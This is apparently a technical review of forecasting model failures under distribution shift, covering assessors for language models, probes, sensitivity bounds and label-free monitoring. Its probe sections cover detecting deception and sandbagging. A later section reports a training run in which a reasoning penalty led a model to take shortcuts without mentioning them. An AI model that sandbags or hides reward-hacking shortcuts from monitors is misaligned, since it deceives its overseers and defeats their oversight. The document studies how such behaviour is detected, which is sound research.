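Whether a language model answers a question correctly depends largely on whether it has the skill or knowledge required. Test results don't record this, so a forecaster has to rely on proxies such as the question's topic, wording and text embedding, the model's stated confidence, and the activity inside the model as it processes the question.

A proxy that works on one set of questions can mislead on another. Suppose a model fails on 60% of questions that need a long calculation and 10% of the rest. In one benchmark, 70% of the physics questions and 10% of the history questions need a long calculation, so the model fails on 45% of the physics questions and 15% of the history questions. A second benchmark asks for definitions in physics and conversions between old calendars in history. If only 10% of its physics questions but 70% of its history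 questions need a long calculation, the model fails on 15% of the physics questions and 45% of the history questions. A forecast based on topic in the first benchmark would wrongly rate the physics questions as more likely to fail, because the link between topic and calculation has changed even though the model's ability to calculate has not.

### Assessors

An assessor is a separate model that predicts how well another model will do on a given input. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the concept in 2022. To build one for a language model, an engineer runs the language model on questions with known answers, marks each answer right (v = 1) or wrong (v = 0), and trains a classifier to predict the mark from the question's features, x. The assessor estimates P(v = 1 | x), the probability of a right answer, and the predicted probability of failure is one minus this.

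An assessor makes its forecast before the language model runs, whereas a verifier checks the answer afterward (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*). An engineer can use the forecast to refuse a question, send it to a stronger model or ask a person to supervise.

Their own experiments, on tabular data, examined what an assessor should learn to predict. For numerical errors, it often helped to train the assessor on a transformed error that levels off for very large mistakes, then convert its predictions back. The researchers suspected that the largest errors are mostly noise, which an assessor can't learn to predict.

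An assessor can also use the results of many language models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the assessor has the full results of 55 models and predicts the results of ten others from their scores on some of the tasks. The paper evaluates predictions separately for new questions from those tasks and for questions from other tasks, which are usually much harder to forecast.

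### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors. It has question-by-question results for 38 open models, with up to 95 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-4o. All of these models predate the leading models of 2026. The assessors train on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to engineering, and the rest of its 11,383 questions are used to choose and test them. They are also tested on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks.

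Assessors may use the language model's internal activity but not its answers. The basic assessors use only the question's text. Each combines one of four ways of turning the text into numbers with one of three simple classifiers, which gives 492 pairs of assessor and model across the 41 models.

Scoring these pairs is awkward because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, also depends on how often the model succeeds. Always forecasting the average success rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.19 for one that is right 75% of the time. PredictaBoard therefore includes Winkler's score, which is 0 for this constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the model's accuracy.

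Its main measure is the predictably valid region, the largest share of questions that the assessor can accept while keeping their error rate within a chosen limit. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, and the 100 questions with the lowest forecasts include 70 of its 250 errors. Rejecting those questions leaves 180 errors among 900 answers, so at a limit of 20% the region covers 90% of the questions. If the assessor ranked questions at random, the error rate would stay at about 25% however many it rejected.

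On new MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors were close to chance. The best had an AUROC of about 0.7 and a Winkler's score of about 0.15. Some pairs had large valid regions at an error limit of 20%, but that limit is fairly easy to meet when the best language model is right 75% of the time. The regions shrank drastically at 10% and almost disappeared for every assessor below 5%. People don't do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge in which participants were only slightly better than random guessing at predicting GPT-4's answers.

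The best pair's errors suggest which proxies its assessor relied on. The assessor overestimated the model's chance of correctly answering short questions that looked straightforward, and underestimated it for very long ones, many of them on law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of correctly answering a long question about a shop owner who took cash to Canada, and GPT-4o got it right. Length and subject are reasonable signs of difficulty, but they can't show whether the model knows the relevant law.

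The assessors trained on MMLU-Pro performed worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration. The valid regions were also smaller, and different pairs ranked highest. These last two findings are hard to interpret. A region can shrink because the language model is less accurate on the new questions, even if the assessor is just as good. Some change in the ranking was also inevitable, because GPT-4o, which was in the best pair on MMLU-Pro, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard. The declines in AUROC and Winkler's score are better evidence that the assessors had learned proxies specific to MMLU-Pro.

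### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the cause of failure more directly by rating each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

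Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a rubric for each scale with three example questions per level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed with the consensus of five people at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

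The ratings can be used to describe a language model by its abilities. For each scale, the researchers plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. They defined the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions in this analysis correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions hundreds of times would lower its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. In the terms used for the camera, the curve is the failure mechanism, and a change in the mix of levels is a latent shift.

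The *Nature* version of the study, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), gives the example of a model that DeepSeek distilled from a larger one. The distilled model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. It solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 0 to 2 on those scales. It solved 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both sets are mathematics, so their topic would not have predicted the difference.

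To forecast individual answers, Zhou and colleagues trained three assessors for each of 15 language models. The first used only the 19 ratings. The second used the average of the question's word vectors. The third, a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters, used the question's full text. The table shows the assessors' AUROCs. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate.

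| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks, average | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks, average | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| New benchmarks, GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks, o1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the embeddings did almost as well as the ratings. This may be largely because they identified which benchmark a question came from, much as a clinical model can learn to recognize the hospital. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so knowing a question's source would help a lot in predicting whether GPT-4o would answer it correctly. This may also be why these AUROCs are higher than PredictaBoard's, whose assessors had to rank questions within a single exam.

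On new benchmarks, forecasts from the embeddings had AUROCs below 0.5 for each of the seven most accurate language models, so they tended to give failures a higher chance of success than actual successes. The design of the test could explain some of this. Withholding a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining data, so even a forecast that used only this average would give the hard questions the highest chance of success. If the researchers ranked the questions from all the benchmarks together, this effect would have lowered the AUROC of every assessor, including the one that used demand ratings.

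Averaged word vectors are also a weak baseline because they discard word order. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger one, and the demand ratings beat it by an average of 0.06 on new benchmarks. The margin was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Llama-3.1-405B, but less than 0.01 for o1. It was below 0.05 for all six models that write out long chains of reasoning, as newer models tend to do. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small margins to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still solved many questions at level 5.

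The ratings had a clearer advantage in predicting success rates on new benchmarks, where they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the embeddings and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Training was also much faster, taking four seconds per language model on a laptop processor, not counting the time to produce the ratings, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

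Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, measured on new questions from familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

A demand rating is still a proxy, though a closer one than topic. It is GPT-4o's estimate of what a question requires. The questions also come from existing benchmarks, where some demands tend to increase together. Ratings on the scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlated above 0.8 with those on two other scales. When a model fails on a question rated high on all three, it is hard to tell from the data which demand caused the failure.

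A language model can also fail on questions it is able to answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds a scale for how readily a model answers. At −2 the model may withhold correct answers, and at +2 it confidently answers questions beyond its abilities. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fail on different questions, and an assessor that uses only the questions' demands will miss the change if an instruction makes a model more cautious.

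### Asking the model

The simplest proxy to collect is the model's own statement about whether it can answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* tested how much of the information in such statements is specific to the model.

In a 2026 study, researchers asked a model 20 times whether it could answer a question and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with a consensus, the average of one yes-or-no judgment from each of many models. The consensus predicted the model's success better in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how hard a question looks to language models in general. If so, it would be least useful for a model whose strengths are unusual.

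In *RPRA* (2026), language models predicted the score that another language model would give their answer. Their accuracy varied widely between datasets. Models that reason at length often predicted more accurately, and small models typically did no better than chance.

Detailed information about a test helps a model predict its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines predictions of how often models behave in certain ways, rather than whether their answers are correct. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when a model had only an abstract description of the test, 0.19 when it also had its own measured history, and 0.24 when it had the exact questions. The researchers attribute the improvement to the information itself rather than to special self-knowledge, since models had no special advantage in using their own records.

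### Linear probes

A language model's internal activity may contain information that its statements leave out. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, or activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. In its most common form, it averages over the tokens:

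score = w · (average activation) + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labeled examples. The engineer then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Probes add very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

The studies below trained probes to detect features of a text or kinds of behavior, not wrong answers. The probes' weights may depend on something that merely occurred alongside the target in the training data, and the same would probably be true of a probe for wrong answers.

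*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimate how well the writer of a text knows a foreign language. Their performance fell by 37.9% on collections of texts not used in training. The researchers think the probes had relied partly on the language and topic of the texts as proxies for the writer's ability.

### Longer inputs and conversations

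In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts, including ordinary coding requests that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

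The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each detector missed and how often it raised a false alarm on ordinary long prompts. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. The rolling probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Detector | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, several turns | False alarms, long prompts |
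|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Rolling probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose relevant tokens score 4 and all others score −1. If 100 of 200 tokens are relevant, the average is 1.5. If 100 of 900,000 are relevant, the average is almost exactly −1, which is what a prompt with no relevant tokens would get. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed cases, but nobody could have chosen it from short prompts.

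Using the highest-scoring window avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more windows that could score highly by chance. (A longer hospital stay has the same effect on a patient's highest sepsis score.) One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. The rolling probe largely avoided both problems without any long training examples. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

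The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of harmful conversations, even though its training data included some conversations. That was roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to classify them. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, passing a case to Gemini only when the probe's score was near the threshold. The combination passed on about 8% of cases and had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

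### Information that a probe doesn't use

When a probe fails on new data, the information may be missing from the activations, or the probe may be using the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguished between these explanations for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to detect deceptive responses in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For comparison, they also trained probes on each of those datasets.

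| Dataset | AUROC, trained on role-playing | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The second column of results shows that the activations did contain the information. Yoo and Skapars then tried to make better use of the role-playing data by splitting the activations into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and keeping only those that helped on the new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights came entirely from the role-playing data did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. But choosing the components required labeled examples from the new dataset, which a forecaster may not have.

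A language model could do part of this job without those labels. It compared the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the difference, and judged whether it would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 components with the best ratings raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the first insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe relied on most tended to reflect surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

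A single label can also cover behaviors that look different inside the model. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes worked well on other datasets in their own cluster but poorly on those in the other, so a good result on one new dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

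To find more general directions, the study had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as characters such as a spin doctor or a fact checker, and averaged the model's activations for each character. Probes that used only the three main directions along which the characters differed did better on most new datasets, though some got worse on the dataset they came from. Many of the test sets were small, the smallest with 22 examples, so results for individual pairs of datasets are imprecise.

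### A penalty that reached written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehavior. This text is a proxy for what the model is doing, and training can make it a less reliable one, for the same reason that acting on the moisture alarm can make the alarm uninformative.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

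The reasoning mentioned 88.8% of shortcuts before the penalty and 63.6% afterward, so mentions had become a weaker proxy for shortcuts. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Even a monitor that caught every mention would have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to missing more than one in three. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

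## Bounds, stress tests and direct measurement

An engineer may suspect that the moisture alarm will behave differently in a new fleet but not know by how much. The engineer can assume a limit on the change and calculate how wrong the forecast could be within that limit.

### Limits on the odds

The odds of condensation are the share of frames with it divided by the share without it. In the source, they are 8/9 given an alarm and 2/81 without one.

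Suppose that in the target each of these odds could be up to G times higher or lower, independently of the other, while the detector still fails on 40% of frames with condensation and 2% of the rest. If the source odds for an alarm state are o, the chance of condensation in the target is between

(o/G) / (1 + o/G) and Go / (1 + Go)

and the failure rate is 0.02 plus 0.38 times that chance. For G = 3, the odds given an alarm are between 8/27 and 8/3, so the chance of condensation is between 22.9% and 72.7%.

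| G | Failure rate with alarm | Failure rate without alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% to 29.6% | 2.3% to 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.9% to 34.0% | 2.2% to 6.9% |
| 10 | 5.1% to 36.2% | 2.1% to 9.5% |

The ranking can reverse only if the lowest possible odds with an alarm fall below the highest possible odds without one:

(8/9) / G < G × (2/81), or G² > 36

Frames with an alarm are therefore at least as risky as the others until G exceeds 6. The number 36 is the ratio between the two source odds, so this ordering holds under a larger change when the proxy is stronger.

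If condensation simply becomes more common, the ranking stays the same, but the true failure rates can still fall outside their intervals. The rise in condensation from 10% to 40% of frames multiplied both odds by 6, so the resulting rates of 34.0% and 6.9% are outside the intervals for G = 3.

G therefore matters a great deal, and the log doesn't determine it. Past differences between sites give some idea of how large it should be. The odds of condensation at depots A and B differed by a factor of 3.9, so G = 3 would have been too small for a forecast moved from one to the other. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses a similar check, which hides one recorded variable at a time to see how large an effect a missing variable might have. It also points out that such bounds leave out sampling error, so a forecast from a small log needs a wider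 interval.

### Related bounds in causal inference

Statisticians developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders. Paul Rosenbaum's 2002 model allows two people with the same recorded characteristics to differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. The marginal sensitivity model, introduced in 2006, instead compares a person's true odds of treatment with the odds predicted from their recorded characteristics. *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023) describes the version that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, in which these odds may differ by a factor of up to Λ in either direction.

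The same number means different things in the two models. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) explains that Rosenbaum's model limits the ratio between the highest and lowest values, whereas the marginal model limits each value separately. A Λ of 3 can therefore allow a ninefold gap. The camera's G is like Λ, so a G of only 6 can reverse a 36-fold difference.

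A more closely related problem is applying the results of a randomized trial to a new population. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) consider an unrecorded variable that changes the effect of treatment and is more common in one population than the other. They limit the change in the outcome instead of the hidden variable, assuming that at each value of the recorded features, the probability of any outcome changes by at most a factor of Λ.

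For the camera, Λ = 3 gives failure rates of 6.6% to 59.6% with an alarm and 1.0% to 8.7% without one. Once Λ exceeds 2.6, the failure rate can be higher without an alarm than with one. Calculating these intervals doesn't require a bench test, because the calculation doesn't use condensation. But if the detector fails on at most 40% of frames in either lens state, the failure rate can't be 59.6%, so knowing the failure mechanism narrows the interval considerably.

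Asiaee and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest Λ that would overturn a conclusion. The equivalent for the camera is to report that the ranking holds up to G = 6. Readers can judge that result without agreeing on a value of G.

### Training for hidden selection

A forecaster can also build such a limit into the forecast. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) considers training data that over-represent some people for unrecorded reasons. One of its examples is the online Household Pulse Survey, which produced implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression compared with a telephone survey, perhaps because the people who answered it differed psychologically from those who didn't.

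Let S = 1 mean that a case entered the training data. Sahoo and colleagues assume that

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ

The recorded features x can affect selection to any extent, but the outcome y can change the probability of selection by at most a factor Γ once x is known. The analyst chooses Γ, and the method finds the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss.

The older approach applies a single limit to the features and the outcome together, which can give odd results. Suppose outcomes are +4 or −4 in one group and +10 or −10 in another, and two-thirds are positive in both. Ordinary training predicts the averages, 1.3 and 3.3. Hidden selection could explain the excess of positive outcomes in either group, so both predictions should shrink. With Γ = 1.25, the method of Sahoo and colleagues halves them. The older approach never changes the first prediction, and at Γ = 1.5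 it reduces the second to 1.0, below the first. In case studies on hospital stays and the online survey, the method of Sahoo and colleagues also had a better trade-off between accuracy in the training data and accuracy in the target.

A robust prediction, however, is chosen to limit the worst-case error, so it isn't a best estimate. When a failure forecast is scored by squared error, the worst case is the possible failure rate closest to 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, so the method moves the forecast toward 50%. With Γ = 2, the failure rate after an alarm could be anywhere from 9.9% to 39.8%, and the robust forecast is 39.8%. With Γ = 3, the robust forecast is 50%. An engineer deciding whether to stop a vehicle would learn more from the interval than from the robust forecast.

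### Searching for the worst shift

In a stress test, the analyst describes a family of possible changes and searches it for the most damaging one. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) does this using only source data. The analyst must specify which variables' distributions may change, which other variables those distributions depend on, what form the change takes and how large it can be.

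The main example is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the source data, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With no limit on how these rates can change, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which isn't worth preparing for. The analyst can instead add a number δ to the log-odds of testing and limit the size of δ. Keeping δ between −ln G and ln G lets the odds change by a factor of up to G in either direction.

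Searching every possible shift exactly can be slow and unreliable, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the source:

loss after the shift ≈ loss in the source + δ × g + ½ × δ² × h

If only the frequency of one binary variable changes, g is the covariance between that variable and the loss, and h measures how the effect curves. If the log recorded condensation, g would be 0.034 and h would be 0.027. The predicted failure rate after tripling the odds of condensation (δ = 1.10) would then be 11.2%, compared with a true rate of 11.5%. The approximation gets worse as the shift grows. If the odds increased sixfold, it would predict 16.3%, compared with a true rate of 17.2%.

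Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicted gender from synthetic faces. Thirty-one parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick appeared in different groups. Within the chosen limit on shift size, the worst shifts the method found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of these shifts, chosen as typical, raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. When the researchers allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop was 23%, so a small drop under one limit is weak evidence of safety under another.

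The variables that shift must also be recorded. The camera's log doesn't include condensation, so the engineer could only test a change in how often the alarm sounds. After condensation rose to 40% of frames, such a test would predict a failure rate of 9.4% instead of 17.2%. Thams and colleagues warn about this kind of false confidence.

### Linear prediction with a noisy proxy

The shifting variable can stay unrecorded if the analyst has a proxy for it in the source and is willing to assume that all the relationships are linear. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study this case. Let A be the amount of water on the lens, X a moisture reading used in the forecast, and Y the size of the detector's error. If A were recorded in the source, the analyst could choose the forecast that minimizes

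average squared error + λ × (the part of the squared error that A predicts)

This forecast has the smallest worst-case error over all shifts in which the average of A² rises to at most 1 + λ times its source value. The analyst chooses λ. A larger λ protects against larger shifts but makes the forecast less accurate in the source.

If a noisy proxy W replaces A in the penalty, the limit falls to 1 + λρ, where ρ is the share of W's variance that comes from A. Suppose A has variance 1, X and Y each equal A plus independent noise of variance 1, and half of W's variance is noise. Ordinary least squares gives X a weight of 0.5. With λ = 4, the weight is 0.83 if the penalty uses A and 0.75 if it uses W. When the average of A² rises to 5, the error is 2.50 with ordinary least squares, 1.83 with A and 1.88 with W, so the noisy proxy provides most of the benefit. In the source, using W raises the error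 from 1.50 with ordinary least squares to 1.63.

W, X and Y alone don't determine ρ, so the analyst doesn't know how large a shift the forecast can withstand. A second proxy with independent noise solves this, because the two proxies vary together only through A. Oberst and colleagues prove that it restores the full guarantee if both proxies respond to every direction in which A can vary.

They tested the method on air pollution in five Chinese cities, leaving out one season at a time and using temperature as the proxy. In 11 of the 20 tests, tuning set λ to zero, which makes the method ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the average error fell only from 0.537 to 0.531. It fell to 0.525 when they used the temperature's mean and variance in the left-out season to choose which shift to prepare for.

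### Tracing a drop in performance

Once some outcomes from the target are available, an analyst can estimate where the extra errors came from. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE, which divides the change in a model's loss into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

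Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the source and the target. These can be compared only at inputs that occur in both, so DISDE defines a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both environments. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- changed inputs, from source to shared: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- changed relation: E_S[R_Q − R_P]
- changed inputs, from shared to target: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

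To estimate S, the analyst trains a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and gives more weight to the inputs it can't reliably classify.

When condensation rises from 10% to 40% of frames, the detector's failure rate rises by 11.4 percentage points. With the alarm as the only input, DISDE attributes 4.9 points to changed inputs (in two terms, 1.3 and 3.6) and 6.5 points to a changed relation between the alarm and failure. The detector and the alarm work exactly as before, but the relation appears to have changed because the failure rate for each alarm state is an average over lens states, and the mix of lens states has changed. If the log recorded condensation, the changed-relation term would be zero and all 11.4 points would count as changed inputs. A large changed-relation term may therefore mean that a variable is missing, but it could also mean that somebody replaced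 the detector.

Cai and colleagues created this situation with US census data. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia were employed, leaving out education, and then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the features and employment. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. They knew to add education because they had removed it, but an analyst with an unexplained drop would have to guess which variable was missing.

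An average drop in accuracy can also hide a much larger drop in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more accuracy than a given tolerance. The analyst sets both the size and the tolerance. If the method finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss.

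In one case study, the average accuracy of a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions fell by 6.1% when it was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. SHIFT identified a subgroup, 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, in which changed inputs had reduced accuracy by 15.4%. The leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

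The second stage of SHIFT flags a variable when the data do not rule it out as an explanation, so a small dataset may leave many flagged. SHIFT also describes subgroups by recorded features. After the rise in condensation, it could find that failures increased by 14.1 points with an alarm and by 4.0 points without one. The engineer would then know where to look, but not that the lenses were wet.

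### Monitoring without outcomes

Outcomes often arrive late or not at all. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. These estimates can be poor as long as they tend to put the worst errors above the others. Using labeled source data, the researchers choose a threshold above which most cases really do have large errors, and then monitor how many new cases exceed it. They rely on the inequality

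share of large errors in the target ≥ share flagged in the target − share flagged wrongly in the source

This holds if wrongly flagged cases make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. That assumption failed in about half of the researchers' tests, though often by less than one percentage point. The method also accounts for repeated checking, which would otherwise produce more false alarms the longer monitoring continued.

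On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its detections were false. An older monitor that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its detections were false. On natural shifts in income data across US states and years, the new monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, with 1.9% of its detections false, while the older one detected 1%.

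If the ranking reverses, the monitor can miss a large rise in failures, as the camera example illustrates. With the moisture alarm as the error estimator, the more sensitive of the paper's two tests amounts to checking whether the alarm sounds on more than 17% of frames. In the earlier example of a muddy target, the overall failure rate rises from 5.8% to 49.8%, but mud rarely sets off the alarm, which still sounds on exactly 17% of frames, so the monitor detects nothing. The paper's assumption holds in this case because fewer frames are wrongly flagged than before, but it protects only against false alarms and not against missed failures.

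A reversed ranking can cause false alarms too. Suppose condensation doubles to 20% of frames, but a heater now clears the lens whenever the alarm sounds. Alarms rise to 24% of frames while the failure rate falls from 5.8% to 3.5%. The monitor would report a harmful shift even though the detector had become safer. The assumption fails by a wide margin here, since wrongly flagged frames rise from 13.6% to 23.5% of all frames.

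### Reliance on a single feature

A model's structure may give some warning before any target data arrive. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one a fixed share of the time, here 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that actually contain the true label.

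Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting payment terms, on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for changed inputs detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the drop. The top feature's share of the model's total feature importance was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.853 with the loss of coverage across these and eight other tasks.

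In two of the three worst tasks, the main feature was the sales document number. A document number can hardly cause a shipping condition, so the model was presumably using it as a proxy for something else, such as the date or the customer. Almost none of the document numbers in the test records had appeared in the training data.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee used the eight supply-chain tasks to choose both the measure and the 40% threshold above which a model counts as vulnerable. Four of the eight additional tasks had no real shift, so their stable coverage is little evidence of whether the measure predicts failures when a shift occurs. The threshold also produced errors in both directions. One task had a top-feature share of 42.6% and lost almost no coverage, and another had a share of 21.1% and lost 15.9 points on average.

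The correlation also varied by type of model. On the supply-chain tasks, it was 0.833 for LightGBM, a gradient-boosting method, but 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. The number of possible labels was another candidate explanation, with a correlation of 0.743 on those tasks. Over all 16 tasks, however, it added nothing once Lee accounted for the top feature's share. Even if the measure holds up, it identifies models that might fail without predicting which cases they will get wrong.

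### Measuring the cause on a sample

The direct remedy is to measure the hidden cause on a small sample. The log already has the alarm and the outcome, so the engineer needs to store some frames from the target and have someone label the condition of the lens. If the cause leaves no trace in the raw input, as with an unrecorded medical treatment, someone has to take a new measurement or ask the people involved, and usually can't do so afterward.

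Each quantity from such a sample answers a different question:

| Quantity | What a difference from the source would mean |
|---|---|
| P(U), how common condensation is | Condensation has become more or less common |
| P(W \| U), the alarm's rates in each lens state | The alarm behaves differently |
| P(fail \| U), the failure rate in each lens state | The detector, or the severity of condensation, has changed |
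| P(U \| W), the chance of condensation in each alarm state | The forecast needs updating |

Labeling a few frames may settle a question that unlabeled data can't, such as whether an alarm share of 38% comes from more condensation or from an alarm that now sounds more often on clear lenses. Condensation is present in 84% of frames with an alarm in the first case and 21% in the second. If the engineer labels ten independent frames with an alarm and chooses the first explanation when more than five have condensation, the choice will be wrong about 1% of the time.

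Labeling the cause can also be more efficient than waiting for failures. If the failure rates are already established as 40% with the cause and 2% without it, labeling 100 lenses in each alarm state gives updated forecasts of 34.0% with an alarm and 6.9% without one. Their standard errors are 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Counting failures on the same frames would give standard errors of 4.7 and 2.5 points, and matching the precision of the labels would take about 12 times as many outcomes for frames with an alarm and 4 times as many for the others. This advantage depends on the failure mechanism being the same, and checking that requires outcomes.

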